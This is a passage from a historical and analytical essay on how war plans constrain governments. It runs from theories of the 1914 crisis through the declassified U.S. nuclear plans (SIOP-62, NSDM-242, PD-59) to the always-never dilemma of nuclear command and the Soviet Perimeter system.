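Van Evera finds all five in July 1914. Joseph Joffre, the French chief of staff, told his cabinet that each day's delay in calling up reservists would cost ten to twelve miles of territory. But governments usually detected each other's secret measures within 6 to 18 hours and responded within a day or two. Van Evera estimates that moving first could gain two to four days at most, and he concludes only that the war was preemptive "in some modest measure." He gives more weight to windows. Russia planned to enlarge its peacetime army by 40 percent over four years, and Germany could have tolerated this if its leaders had trusted their own defenses.

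Alliances and secrecy made restraint harder. All of Russia's war plans were offensive, so Britain could not ask it to make only defensive preparations. Britain had to either ask Russia to remain unprepared or accept steps that Germany would find threatening. Germany never clearly explained that its mobilization meant war, probably to keep its planned surprise attack on Liège secret. As a result, British leaders did not see how urgent it was to stop Russia from mobilizing.

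In Van Evera's account, war plans were rigid because planners prepared only the options they thought it would be wise to use. Russian officers thought it dangerous to mobilize against Austria-Hungary alone, and he suggests that they may have avoided planning for it because ministers might have ordered it. He admits that there is little direct evidence of this motive and infers it from the officers' other opinions. If he is right, the technical obstacle that Russia's ministers met in July existed partly because officers had earlier decided to limit the ministers' options.

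Evidence about what German officers expected fits the theory less well. 1914-1918-Online's *Pre-war Military Planning* (2019) reports research by the historian Stig Förster showing that the younger Moltke and nearly every other senior officer foresaw a long war. The main exception was Moltke's predecessor, Alfred von Schlieffen. Moltke dropped Schlieffen's idea of marching through the Netherlands because he wanted neutral Dutch ports to supply Germany during a blockade. This left the army a narrower route through Belgium. Stein (2021) points out in *Pre-war Military Planning (Germany)* that Moltke therefore had to plan an early attack on Liège. That attack, the part of the German plan that left the least time for diplomacy, thus resulted partly from preparing for a long war. Like the rest of the army's leadership, Moltke still believed in attacking, but not because he expected an easy victory.

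Van Evera says his conclusion holds whether German leaders were aggressive or cautious, since belief in the offensive would have fed the ambitions of aggressive leaders and the fears of cautious ones. That makes the theory hard to test on this war alone. The general theory is also open to dispute, since Trager (2024), in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, uses a formal model to argue that a greater offensive advantage can sometimes lead to better outcomes.

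### Officers' interests and weak civilian oversight

In *Civil-Military Relations and the Cult of the Offensive, 1914 and 1984*, Snyder (1984) studied the French, German and Russian staffs to explain why the belief in the offensive would have persisted if it was mistaken. He argues that offensive plans suit armies, and that armies get their way when relations between officers and civilians break down. The breakdown took a different form in each country.

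German civilians left war planning to the General Staff. Chancellor Bernhard von Bülow immediately deferred to Schlieffen on learning that he intended to violate Belgian neutrality. The staff also tested its plans poorly. In 1912, after Austria-Hungary complained that it would have to face Russia with little help, the staff played a war game in which Germany attacked Russia first. France overran the German defenses in the west, which seemed to prove that Germany had to attack France first. But the organizers had added Belgian and Dutch troops to the French side and made the defending force unrealistically small. Games played around 1900 had shown that even a small force could hold. A plan that joined mobilization to attack did not suit German diplomacy, which, in Snyder's account, was aimed at minor successes without a major war.

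In France, the argument was really about conscription. All parties agreed that only a disciplined, professional army could carry out an offensive. After the Dreyfus affair, in which the army had wrongly convicted a Jewish officer of treason, republican governments distrusted the officer corps and cut military service to two years. This gave officers who wanted longer service a reason to favor an offensive doctrine, which was thought to require it. In 1911 they helped remove General Victor-Constant Michel, who wanted to use reservists to defend the Belgian border, where the main German attack came in 1914. Joffre replaced him, and three-year service returned in 1913.

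Russia's planners could not agree on whom to attack. General Yuri Danilov of the general staff wanted to attack Germany, while General Mikhail Alekseyev, responsible for the Austrian front, wanted to attack Austria-Hungary. Both had powerful supporters and no civilian could decide between them, so Russia adopted both offensives, with too few troops for either.

Snyder's best evidence is the change within France. Before the Dreyfus affair, civilian ministers who respected the army had agreed with it on plans that mixed attack and defense. His account would be weaker if an army under firm civilian control was just as devoted to attacking, and Britain seems to have had one. Van Evera quotes British generals who were as scornful of the defensive as any German. In Germany, Stein notes, political leaders explicitly approved the operational plans but refused the generals' repeated calls for preventive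 war, so the staff did not simply take power from the government.

In *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), a study of France, Britain and Germany between the world wars, Barry Posen argued that military organizations generally prefer the offensive because it reduces uncertainty. An attacker chooses the time and place, so staff officers can settle more of the campaign in advance, while a defender has to wait and improvise. Sagan (1986), in *1914 Revisited*, lists other reasons such theories give for this preference, including larger budgets, more prestige and more freedom from civilian interference. Posen expected governments to overrule these preferences when they felt seriously threatened.

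Armies do not always behave this way. Before 1912 the Prussian War Ministry resisted enlarging the German army, partly because it feared that more reservists would lower the army's quality. Danilov's 1910 plan was purely defensive, though he had the same professional interests as other staff officers. The clearest exception is the French army of the 1930s, which planned to fight from behind fortifications. Posen attributed this largely to France's need for British help in a long war.

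### Culture and alliances

Elizabeth Kier's *Imagining War* (1997) attributed the French army's defensive doctrine to the army's culture. In 1928 parliament cut conscription to one year, more because of the army's place in French politics than because of Germany. French officers could not imagine attacking with such briefly trained men, so they planned to defend. Officers elsewhere thought similar conscripts could attack. Kier's explanation would be wrong if the army had settled on a defensive doctrine before the length of service became an issue.

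Snyder's and Kier's accounts are more compatible than their labels suggest. French officers held the same view of short-service conscripts before 1914 and in the 1930s. They used it to win a longer term of service in 1913, when the army planned to attack, but were left with a short term after 1928, when the army planned to defend. *War Without Policy*, a study of German military thought from 1866 to 1914, also makes a cultural argument, that the German army came to reject the idea that policy should govern war.

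Sagan thinks this focus on officers hides the political reasons for attacking. A state whose ally is exposed may have to take the offensive even if it wants nothing for itself. Russia could protect Serbia only by attacking Austria-Hungary, and France could help Russia only by attacking Germany. Sagan also denies that the German plan was foolish. It exploited real weaknesses in Germany's opponents and brought German troops close to Paris in September 1914.

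Russian planning supports Sagan's argument that states planned offensives to protect exposed allies. Danilov replaced his defensive plan with an attack on East Prussia in 1913 because he feared that France would otherwise fall. German planning supports the argument less, because Germany's exposed ally was Austria-Hungary, yet the plan sent most of the German army against France. Concern for Austria-Hungary does not explain that choice. Territorial ambition might, and Sagan also counts it among the political motives for offensive plans.

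Sagan accepts that defensive doctrines would probably have kept the 1914 crisis from spreading, but thinks they would have weakened the deterrence that protected allies. In 1938 and 1939, France's defensive strategy left it unable to help its Eastern European allies against Nazi Germany. Van Evera later acknowledged that offensive forces can be needed to defend allies, but maintained that the advantage of the offensive is more often imagined than real.

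### How a changing plan can still be rigid

None of these motives explains why a government could not change its plan once the crisis had begun. *Organizational Routines and the Causes of War* (Levy 1986) offers an explanation based on military routines. A large army can act only through procedures that its members have prepared and practiced, and each procedure depends on others. In a crisis, leaders can choose among existing routines but have no time to create new ones. On this view, a plan can bind a government even if nobody had a selfish reason for writing it. The explanation is weaker where staffs did change course at short notice, or where someone had deliberately removed an alternative.

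The European record includes many late changes. In *War Planning*, the opening chapter of the volume he edited with Herwig, Hamilton objects to the word "plan" because it suggests something final. France was on its seventeenth plan in 1914, and Russia used a modified version of its Mobilization Schedule No. 19A. Hamilton describes much of the planning as murky, with anxious, poorly informed people reversing themselves at the last minute. At one point in the crisis, two groups of Italian leaders were preparing to carry out different plans. Austria-Hungary broke off its attack on Serbia to move armies against Russia, and lost a third of its forces in a badly managed offensive on that front.

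These findings are compatible with Levy's because they concern different lengths of time. The German staff could change almost anything in its yearly revisions, but in the last week of July the government had only the current version. Austria-Hungary's experience suggests that armies could depart from a plan mid-campaign, but with terrible consequences.

The dispute over the Schlieffen plan bears on when German planning lost its flexibility. For decades, historians treated a memorandum Schlieffen wrote around his retirement at the end of 1905 as the basis of Germany's war plan. Terence Zuber, a retired American army officer and historian, has argued since 1999 that it was never a war plan. The memorandum describes a war against France without a Russian front, and it uses 96 divisions when Germany had only 72. Zuber concludes that Schlieffen was arguing for a larger army. In his last war game,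 in late 1905, Schlieffen had Germany defend on both fronts and use its railways to counterattack. His deployments for a two-front war also varied widely. The plan of October 1899 put 45 divisions in the west and 23 in the east, while the plan for 1900/01 put 24 in the west and 44 in the east.

Most historians have rejected Zuber's conclusion, including Gerhard Gross, who answered with an article titled "There Was a Schlieffen Plan." According to 1914-1918-Online, Terence Holmes and Robert Foley found that Schlieffen was more flexible than older histories allowed. The memorandum made sense at the time because Russia had just lost a war to Japan and was in the middle of a revolution, so Germany could risk sending nearly all its troops west. Zuber replies that German intelligence still estimated in 1906 that Russia could use about 25 divisions against Germany. According to *The Schlieffen Plan,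 part 3*, Annika Mombauer, another critic, thinks the debate changes little in what we know about the war's origins.

Under Schlieffen, the German staff prepared alternative plans and shifted the army's main strength from one front to the other within a few years. Moltke dropped the last eastern option in 1913, in peacetime, when he had months to consider the alternatives.

### Whose commitment is it?

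In Schelling's theory, the state that binds itself also chooses the terms. These studies suggest that a commitment may instead reflect the interests of the people who draft it. This is most plausible where drafters leave out options their government would want, as Russian officers may have done, or rig the tests a plan has to pass, as the German staff did in 1912. It is less plausible where the government understood the terms and accepted them. German chancellors knew the army would march through Belgium and let the plan stand, although the staff hid the attack on Liège from Bethmann. The question of whose interests a plan reflects also arises with the Strategic Air Command, the American bomber force whose officers did much of the planning for nuclear war.

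## Declassified nuclear plans: from the all-out SIOP-62 to flexible response

In 1960, officers of the Strategic Air Command (SAC) did most of the work on the first Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP), the American plan for nuclear war. Until then, each commander with nuclear weapons had planned his own attacks, so bombers, carrier aircraft and fighter-bombers in Europe and Asia often had the same targets. Conferences meant to coordinate them had not worked well. The new plan combined these forces in a single attack on the Soviet Union, China and their allies. It took effect in April 1961 as SIOP-62, named for fiscal year 1962. The president could decide whether to carry out the plan but could change very little about how it was carried out.

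### How the planners built SIOP-62

The fullest account of the plan is *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (1961), the Joint Chiefs of Staff's briefing for President John F. Kennedy in September 1961. It traces the plan to Study No. 2009, in which a staff under Lieutenant General Hickey compared retaliating against mainly military targets, mainly cities and industry, or an "optimum mix" of both. Hickey's staff found shortcomings in the first two options and concluded that the United States should prevail if it successfully attacked the mix. President Dwight D. Eisenhower approved the mix in February 1960, with a minimum 75 percent chance of getting a weapon to the release point for each target.

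General Thomas Power, SAC's commander, then took charge of a joint planning staff at his own headquarters in Nebraska. The staff screened a list of more than 80,000 potential targets and kept 3,729 installations. Because many were close enough together for one weapon to destroy several, 1,060 aim points covered them all. *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill* (Burr, 2007), a commentary on SAC's internal histories, gives 1,043 aim points, 706 of them in the Soviet Union. The difference probably reflects changes to the plan between its completion and Kennedy's briefing.

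The required assurance largely determined how many weapons each aim point received. Suppose each weapon has a 60 percent chance of arriving and exploding. Two weapons are enough for a 75 percent standard, since both fail only 16 percent of the time. A 95 percent standard requires four weapons, and on average 2.4 of them will explode. SIOP-62 averaged 85 percent, but the planners required 95 percent for targets that directly threatened the United States. One bomb of about 20 kilotons devastated Nagasaki in 1945. According to the National Security Archive's *U.S. Nuclear War Plans A "Hazard to Ourselves"* (2004), a Soviet city of that size would have received three 80-kiloton weapons under the planners' damage standards.

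Nobody had the job of asking whether so many weapons were necessary. *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War* (Burr, 2020) says that the staff found targets for every weapon the services made available. Admiral Roy Johnson, later Power's deputy on the staff, said that overkill built up SAC's prestige and created a need for more forces and a larger budget. His account largely matches what the organizational theories of war planning would predict.

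SIOP-62 had 14 options, but they differed mainly in how long the forces had to prepare. None offered the president a smaller attack to answer a smaller provocation. Under Option 1, for a surprise attack with about 15 minutes' warning, 1,004 aircraft and missiles could leave at once with 1,685 weapons. After six hours, 1,658 aircraft and missiles would be ready. Under Option 14, with 14 hours or more to prepare, the whole force of 2,244 would carry 3,267 weapons.

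### What "designed for execution as a whole" meant

The Joint Chiefs told Kennedy that the plan was "designed for execution as a whole," because later attacks relied on the results of earlier ones. The first weapons would fall on air defenses at the edge of enemy territory. Aircraft would then bomb their way inward along corridors, destroying deeper defenses. Planners had timed the arrivals so that American weapons would not destroy American aircraft. If the president left out part of the attack, crews might run into defenses that the omitted part was meant to destroy. In 1914, German railway officers resisted changes to one part of their schedule for a similar reason.

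The president could still withhold some strikes. Planners had made it possible to spare any or all of the Soviet satellite states, except for their air defenses. He could also rule out a whole category of targets, such as cities, but the Joint Chiefs warned of "grave risks" in doing so because most of the weapons he held back might not survive for later use. About 800 of the roughly 1,000 aim points were military, and many of those lay near cities. Soviet leaders might therefore fail to recognize an attack on military targets alone, even if Washington announced it, and fallout would still cause many millions of casualties.

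After the order went out, there was "no effective mechanism for rapid rework of the plan." The staff had needed four months to match weapons, routes and arrival times, and it could not repeat that work during a war. Commanders could recall bombers they had launched early, but not missiles.

The Joint Chiefs' reason for keeping the plan simple was that a Soviet attack would wreck headquarters and communications, and too many options might confuse the surviving commanders and prevent them from retaliating effectively. This argument is much weaker for a preemptive attack, which the president would order while communications still worked, and SIOP-62 was meant for that case too. The Joint Chiefs told Kennedy that the damage to the United States depended above all on whether it struck first or second. In interviews that Burr reports, Soviet generals said they had wanted a preemptive option because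 they feared an American first strike in a crisis. Both sides thus had grounds for the reciprocal fear that Schelling described.

### Casualty estimates and objections

In June 1961, during a crisis over West Berlin, the Joint Chiefs estimated that the plan's full force would kill about 108 million of the Soviet Union's 217 million people and about 104 million people in China, according to the National Security Archive. The alert force alone would cause about 80 million Soviet casualties. Poland, which had Soviet air defenses on its territory, would suffer 2.6 million. Yet even a preemptive attack would severely damage only 42 percent of the Soviet Union's strategic attack forces, leaving plenty for retaliation.

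Eisenhower approved the plan but reportedly said later that it frightened the devil out of him. His science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, thought the damage standards might lead to overkill and inflate the demand for forces. Strategic Air Command's *History of the Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff* (1964) records that he also questioned why the first strike used the follow-on forces when the alert force would do extensive damage by itself. The Army, the Navy and the commanders in the Atlantic and Pacific complained that the planners counted blast but ignored fire and radiation, and so assigned too many weapons. Navy leaders feared that fallout would endanger Americans as well as the enemy.

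Power thought the existing guidance was good enough for the next plan too. In August 1961 he received the results of a Navy war game that simulated SIOP-62. He called the game's assumptions unrealistic and complained that civilian organizations had seen secret information about American weaknesses. Power then stopped his own staff's games between opposing teams, had the information from them destroyed, and asked the Joint Chiefs to stop other commands' games involving SAC. The Navy was confident that no secrets had leaked. Whatever his motives, these steps made the plan harder to test.

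The commandant of the Marine Corps objected that the plan had a single target list for the Communist countries, whether or not they were at war with the United States. The Joint Chiefs estimated that nearly half of the people killed would be Chinese. The plan's options for withholding attacks on particular countries covered only the Soviet satellites, so sparing China would have required a special order during the crisis.

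Rubel, then an assistant director of research and engineering at the Defense Department, recalls in *Doomsday Delayed* how selected civilian officials first learned of these arrangements. He presents the plan as designed to kill civilians in both China and the Soviet Union. He describes a similar problem with the Minuteman missile, which the Air Force originally meant to launch by whole squadrons. A president who wanted to fire a few missiles could not have done so, and an accident or an unauthorized order might have launched dozens. Rubel's account is a critic's memoir, written decades later, but the briefing independently confirms how little of the plan a president could change.

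### SIOP-63 and the attempt to spare cities

Kennedy's secretary of defense, Robert McNamara, wanted real choices in how to fight a nuclear war. In May 1961 his deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, asked commanders for ways to hold forces in reserve, avoid cities and government centers, and leave out individual countries. The commanders agreed that more options were desirable but warned against plans their forces could not carry out. New guidance reached Power's staff in October, and SIOP-63 took effect on 1 August 1962.

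The new plan divided its targets into three tasks. Task I covered nuclear forces, Task II other military forces outside major cities, and Task III military forces, industry and government centers in cities. The president could preempt with Task I alone or with Tasks I and II, and he could retaliate with either of those options or with all three tasks. He could also spare China or any satellite state. SAC's historians counted as many as 4,000 possible courses of action.

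Many of these choices would have been hard to use. When options competed for forces, planners had instructions to favor the retaliatory attack on everything. Retaliation against nuclear forces alone had the lowest priority, and General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, doubted that anyone would order it. The United States had too few missiles to keep any in a protected reserve. SAC's historians also expected an attack to degrade or destroy the communications that a selective response required. The plan remained enormous, with about 80 weapons assigned to greater Moscow, and planners could not always keep fallout on friendly and neutral countries within the Joint Chiefs' limits.

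McNamara explained the strategy to NATO ministers in Athens in May 1962 and to the public in Ann Arbor, Michigan, in June. At Ann Arbor, he said that the main aim in a nuclear war should be to destroy the enemy's forces, not his civilians. If the United States kept enough weapons in reserve to destroy Soviet society, Soviet leaders would have "the strongest imaginable incentive to refrain from striking our own cities." Like Schelling's gradual threats, this depends on the other side having something left to lose, but the other side must also understand the offer. *Philosophy of the Secretary of Defense on Nuclear War*, a digest of McNamara's statements, says that success depended heavily on telling potential enemies about American capabilities and intentions. SAC's historians observed that nobody knew whether the Soviet Union would accept the reasoning and plan accordingly.

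According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *McNamara's "No Cities" Speech* (2011), the speech caused an uproar, partly because people feared that a limited war would make nuclear use more likely. McNamara soon emphasized "assured destruction" instead, which he defined in 1963 as the ability to kill 30 percent of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry. This was a standard for deciding how many weapons to buy, and the options in SIOP-63 stayed in place.

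### Flexible response in NATO

The Kennedy administration also used "flexible response" more broadly to mean responding to Soviet provocations initially without nuclear weapons, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VIII*. In 1961, officials worked out a sequence of responses for Berlin. It began with small probes of the access routes, followed by economic and naval pressure, conventional fighting, selective nuclear attacks and finally general nuclear war. The sequence gave the president several steps to take before he reached the SIOP.

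The allies agreed on flexible response in 1967 in a strategy document, MC 14/3, whose final text NATO dates 16 January 1968. The strategy called for a full range of forces, from conventional to strategic nuclear, and for using any warning time to send reinforcements that would show the alliance's determination. It gave governments usable options below the nuclear level, as long as they kept enough conventional forces to carry them out. The strategy did not add options for smaller attacks to the president's choices within the SIOP, which kept the basic form of SIOP-63 until the mid-1970s.

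### NSDM-242: limited options by presidential order

Richard Nixon heard his first SIOP briefing a week after taking office in January 1969, and it appalled him. Burr (2005), in *To Have the Only Option That of Killing 80 Million People*, gives the approximate size of the five options in 1971:

| Type of attack | Targets | Weapons | Installations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemptive | Nuclear forces | 3,200 | 1,700 |
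| Preemptive | Nuclear and other military forces | 3,500 | 2,200 |
| Preemptive | Military forces, cities and industry | 4,200 | 6,500 |
| Retaliatory | Nuclear and other military forces | 3,200 | 2,100 |
| Retaliatory | Military forces, cities and industry | 4,000 | 6,400 |

The smallest attacks now needed about as many weapons as all of SIOP-62. Retaliation against nuclear forces alone, which Lemnitzer had doubted, was no longer one of the options.

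Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, said that having no option except killing 80 million people was "the height of immorality." In 1972 a Pentagon panel under John Foster proposed adding limited, regional and selective attacks. Nixon ordered planning for such attacks on 17 January 1974 in National Security Decision Memorandum 242 (NSDM-242). James Schlesinger, the secretary of defense, argued that the country needed options "other than suicide or surrender," according to *Schlesinger's Limited Nuclear Options* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2006). The detailed instructions he signed in April described the major attacks at length but covered the limited ones only in general terms.

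Officials could not agree on how large a limited attack should be. SAC's commander, General John Meyer, doubted that Soviet leaders would regard anything beyond a few missiles as limited. The Federation of American Scientists' *"Too Mild a Nuclear Option"?* describes a 1974 memorandum in which Kissinger said that too mild an option would probably convince the enemy to persevere, respond in kind, or both. The National Security Archive's *1974 U.S. War Game Launched 54 Nuclear Weapons in Iran* (2015) describes an American war game that treated 54 nuclear weapons, used in Iran against a Soviet invasion, as "limited use" for signaling. That might have been enough for Kissinger, but it was far more than Meyer thought Soviet leaders would see as limited.

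The next plan, SIOP-5, took effect in early 1976 and included no limited strikes. Burr's *The Limits of Limited Nuclear War* describes planners who stalled and questioned whether civilians should be involved in targeting at all. By mid-1975, Kissinger was complaining that the SIOP was unchanged and that the staff in Omaha had gained only "some theoretical planning capability."

### PD-59: plans that could change during a war

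When Jimmy Carter became president in 1977, his national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, found that most of the attack options were still massive. *Presidential Directive/NSC-59* (Carter, 1980), usually called PD-59, replaced NSDM-242. It gave priority to military forces and command centers as targets, and called for a lasting reserve and for staffs that could prepare new attacks at short notice. The Joint Chiefs had admitted to Kennedy in 1961 that nobody could rework the plan once a war had begun, and the staffs were meant to address that weakness.

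William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, wanted American forces to "look-shoot-look." They would find a target, strike it, assess the damage and then choose what to do next. This required much more of communications, as a White House comparison in the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations of the United States 1977–1980 Volume IV National Security Policy* shows. Under NSDM-242, communications had to carry launch orders and allow talks with Moscow. Under PD-59, they also had to guide forces toward new and moving targets throughout a long war. PD-59 included a prepared option for launch on warning, which meant launching missiles on sensor reports before any warhead had landed. Members of Brzezinski's staff had objected that this was very dangerous, according to the National Security Archive's *Jimmy Carter's Controversial Nuclear Targeting Directive PD-59 Declassified* (2012).

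Commanders followed the new guidance loosely. Burr writes that options that supposedly spared cities would have destroyed them, and that none of the available attacks was meaningfully limited. Civilian officials discovered this only years later. They gained some control over the planning in the mid-1980s, but did not review it thoroughly until after the Cold War. Burr's earlier accounts had dated the first truly limited options to the late 1970s and early 1980s, so small attacks may have appeared on the list of options before a president could rely on them. Odom concluded that little or nothing of consequence had been done to carry out the change.

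### The dispute over limited options

Supporters of limited options argued that a president who can only destroy a country or do nothing may choose destruction. Brzezinski thought all-out war became more likely if it was the only kind of nuclear war the United States could fight. In 1973, an interagency review found no guarantee that anyone could control escalation, but judged trying to control it the most promising way to limit damage. When PD-59 became public, Samuel Huntington, a political scientist who had worked for Carter's National Security Council, told The Harvard Crimson that the directive allowed a "measured, moderate response" (*Local Experts Disagree on Nuclear Strategy*).

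Opponents answered that a president might be more willing to use nuclear weapons if he thought he could use only a few. A committee that Kissinger himself chaired had warned in 1972 that smaller strikes could be "more tempting" in a crisis. Winston Lord, one of his closest advisers, feared that planning for many small uses would make nuclear weapons seem routine. The Joint Chiefs objected that if the United States attacked a few missile bases, Soviet commanders might launch their other vulnerable weapons before a second attack could destroy them, which would turn a small strike into a large war.

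The two sides would have needed to know three probabilities. Let *a* be the chance that a president uses nuclear weapons in a crisis when an all-out attack is the only option. Let *b* be the chance that he uses them when he can start with a limited attack, and *e* the chance that a limited attack leads to all-out war. Limited options lower the risk of all-out war only if *b* × *e* is smaller than *a*. If *e* is 50 percent, they raise the risk when they more than double the chance of nuclear use. If *e* is 80 percent, they raise it when they increase that chance by more than a quarter.

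Nobody had good evidence about *e*, and there has never been a nuclear exchange to provide it. Kissinger expected Soviet leaders to look for excuses not to escalate, while R. Jack Smith of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) thought that responses would probably become irrational once nuclear weapons started landing. According to a CIA study of August 1974, the Soviet Union would probably develop some capacity for limited nuclear war in Europe, but was less likely to accept limits in a war between the American and Soviet homelands.

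America's allies had reasons to distrust both all-out and limited nuclear plans. If an all-out attack was the only choice, they might doubt that an American president would risk New York to save Hamburg. General Richard Yudkin of the Air Force argued in 1969 that a smaller option would make American promises to allies more believable. But limited options might suggest that the United States meant to confine a nuclear war to Europe. The 1973 review warned of damage to relations within NATO. Some of its participants thought war would become more likely if an adversary believed the United States would not use its main strategic forces in response to a local attack.

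The plans also differed on whether to leave Soviet leaders able to stop a war. The 1972 committee advised against any attack that could weaken Moscow's control over its nuclear weapons. In 1980, PD-59 made Soviet command centers priority targets. Jeremy Stone, the director of the Federation of American Scientists, asked who would be left to end the war if the United States destroyed them.

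## Designs for nuclear command: the always-never dilemma and the Soviet Perimeter system

A government that might lose its leaders and headquarters in the first minutes of a nuclear war must decide beforehand who could still order retaliation. American planners had worried about the sudden loss of Washington since at least 1950. Soviet planners gained another reason to worry about Moscow in 1980, when the U.S. directive PD-59 made their command centers priority targets. Both countries' arrangements for keeping weapons usable after such an attack also made it easier to use them by mistake or without permission.

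### The always-never dilemma

Leaders want nuclear weapons always to be available, even after a surprise attack, and never to go off by accident or without proper authority. The political scientist Peter Feaver calls this the always-never dilemma. Measures that make sure the weapons work when a legitimate order arrives are called positive control, and measures that prevent any other use are called negative control. In *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, Feaver and Geers add a third demand, that civilians should control these weapons far more tightly than ordinary ones. They describe the American system as a series of compromises among the three.

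Some compromises guard against unauthorized launch while making a valid launch only slightly less reliable. Under the two-person rule, no one may handle or launch a nuclear weapon alone. In an American missile bunker, two officers have to turn their keys at the same moment, and the keys are too far apart for one person to reach both. Suppose each officer would carry out a valid order 99 percent of the time, and the chance of either one trying to launch without an order is 1 in 10,000. If the two officers act independently, a valid order still succeeds 98 percent of the time, while the chance of an unauthorized launch falls to 1 in 100 million. The real gain is smaller because the officers share training and information, and the rule gives no protection against a false order that convinces them both.

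Coded locks involve a harder choice. A locked weapon will not arm until someone enters the right code, so a rogue crew or a thief cannot use it. But if everyone who knows the code dies in the first attack, no one can use the weapon to retaliate. According to *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (Thompson, 2009), McNamara ordered such locks in 1962, and an irritated Strategic Air Command set all its codes to strings of zeros, which the Defense Department discovered only in 1977. The Air Force has denied using such a code on its Minuteman missiles. Even properly set locks restrain mainly the lower ranks. In *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (1993), Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer who became a leading researcher on nuclear command, wrote that the American and Russian military establishments both held all the codes needed for an all-out attack, whatever the public believed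 about presidential control.

### Delegating the decision in advance

President Eisenhower prepared for the possible loss of Washington by authorizing some commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons. Instructions based on an authorization of May 1957 allowed them to do so when "the urgency of time and circumstances clearly does not permit" a decision by the president or a successor. Eisenhower wrote parts of the instructions himself and wanted every commander briefed on their intent as well as their wording. From his presidency to Gerald Ford's in the 1970s, as many as seven senior commanders held this authority.

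Feaver and Geers see advantages in this. An enemy gains less by killing the president, and a commander who retaliates is still carrying out a president's orders. The president can write the terms as narrowly as he likes and take the authority back once communications return. Relying instead on the constitutional line of succession would probably be too slow, and few of the officials in it would know the war plans. Passing command down the military hierarchy could produce several acting presidents at once, as officials lost contact and then regained it.

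Advance delegation, however, weakens the protection that coded locks provide. A commander who may have to act after losing all contact with Washington must already hold everything needed for a valid launch order, so he can make an unauthorized order look genuine to everyone below him. Safety then depends on him following the terms of the delegation, and some commanders took a broad view of their role. General Curtis LeMay, then head of SAC, told a presidential commission in 1957 that he would destroy Soviet aircraft before they took off if he saw them massing for an attack. Arceneaux (2023) argues in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability* that letting lower-level commanders use nuclear weapons early in a crisis makes unintended escalation more likely, even if neither side crosses an established red line.

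Instructions written in advance can also remain in force after the situation they were written for has changed. A plan called Furtherance provided for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president was dead or missing. In October 1968, Lyndon Johnson's advisers recommended changing it to allow a response against only one of the two countries and to keep the response to a conventional attack non-nuclear. The commandant of the Marine Corps had made the same objection about China to SIOP-62 years earlier. The United States reportedly planned to revoke some or all of these delegations in 1976, and the public does not know whether any remain.

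Britain relies on letters of last resort. A new prime minister writes by hand to the commander of each missile submarine, who keeps the letter in a safe and opens it only after concluding that the British government no longer exists. The letter may tell him to retaliate, hold back or use his own judgment. When the prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unread. A hidden submarine can wait for hours or days, so its commander has time to check whether the government still exists. He must be able to fire without help from London, which favors positive control. An attacker knows that the letters exist but not what they contain, so it cannot count on British restraint.

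### What Perimeter was for

The Soviet Union prepared for the possible loss of its leaders partly by automating its command system. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, by the nuclear researcher Pavel Podvig, describes the wider system (Podvig 2025). In the late 1960s, a high-level commission recommended that the Soviet Union ride out an attack and then retaliate. Planners rejected launch on warning because American missiles were not yet accurate enough to destroy most Soviet silos, and Soviet radars would have detected incoming missiles too late to allow much time for a decision. For negative control, the designers required an unauthorized launch to be about as improbable as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid.

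In peacetime, the Soviet launch system physically could not carry out a launch order. If sensors reported an attack, the duty officer at the General Staff would set up a conference call, which probably had to include the general secretary, the minister of defense and the chief of the General Staff. They could then send a preliminary command, which connected the launch system but did not launch any missiles. After that, the General Staff would wait for confirmation of the attack, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. The leaders could still decide not to respond, for example if a single missile looked like an accident.

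The drawback was that the explosions might kill the leaders before they could give the order. Perimeter, known in the West as "Dead Hand," was meant to get the order through anyway. Thompson's account, based largely on interviews with Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet colonel who helped build it, gives these steps:

1. In a crisis, a high official switches the system on. Until then it is semi-dormant.
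2. Seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.
3. If they find any, the system checks for a working link to the General Staff. If a link remains and no further signs of attack appear for some time, probably between 15 minutes and an hour, the system shuts down, because living leaders can presumably decide for themselves.
4. If the link is dead, authority to launch passes to the crew on duty in a deep bunker, bypassing the normal chain of command.
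5. If the crew decides to launch, command rockets take off from hardened silos and broadcast coded orders to the surviving missiles as they fly.

In Podvig's account, the preliminary command serves as the first step. It connects the launch system and also authorizes a reserve command post to launch if the post detects explosions and loses contact with both the leadership and the General Staff.

### How much was automatic?

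Most public information about Perimeter comes from a few people. Yarynich served for 30 years in the Strategic Rocket Forces and the General Staff. According to West Hawaii Today (2012), his superiors assigned him to perfect the system when it was in trouble. Alexander Zheleznyakov, a former Soviet space official, confirmed to Thompson that Perimeter existed and explained its purpose. Blair interviewed Russians who had designed and operated it and checked key details with American officials. The journalist David Hoffman told its history in his 2009 book *The Dead Hand*. Thompson, Hoffman and Podvig all draw on Yarynich, so these accounts support one another less than their number suggests.

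A test on 13 November 1984 provides some outside evidence. American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles launched 40 minutes apart, and Blair later worked out how they were connected. The General Staff, using a simulated war room in Leningrad, sent a message to a radio station near Moscow. The station sent a launch order to a communications rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site, and the rocket relayed it in flight to a heavy missile in Kazakhstan, which flew to a target area in Kamchatka. The test is good evidence that the rockets could pass on an order, but it provides little evidence about who would have made the decision in a war, because the General Staff started the exercise.

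The accounts differ on this point. Beudot's essay *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, which relies heavily on Hoffman's book, gives Hoffman's version.

| Account | What the machines would do | What people would do |
|---|---|---|
| Blair | Detect explosions and lost contact, put together the launch order and send it to the rockets | The General Staff activates the system; a small team carries out "certain mechanical procedures" |
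| Yarynich, as Thompson reports | Check the conditions and transfer authority to launch | The bunker crew can launch or refuse |
| Hoffman, as Beudot reports | Check the conditions | Three duty officers decide, but a well-drilled crew would probably launch |
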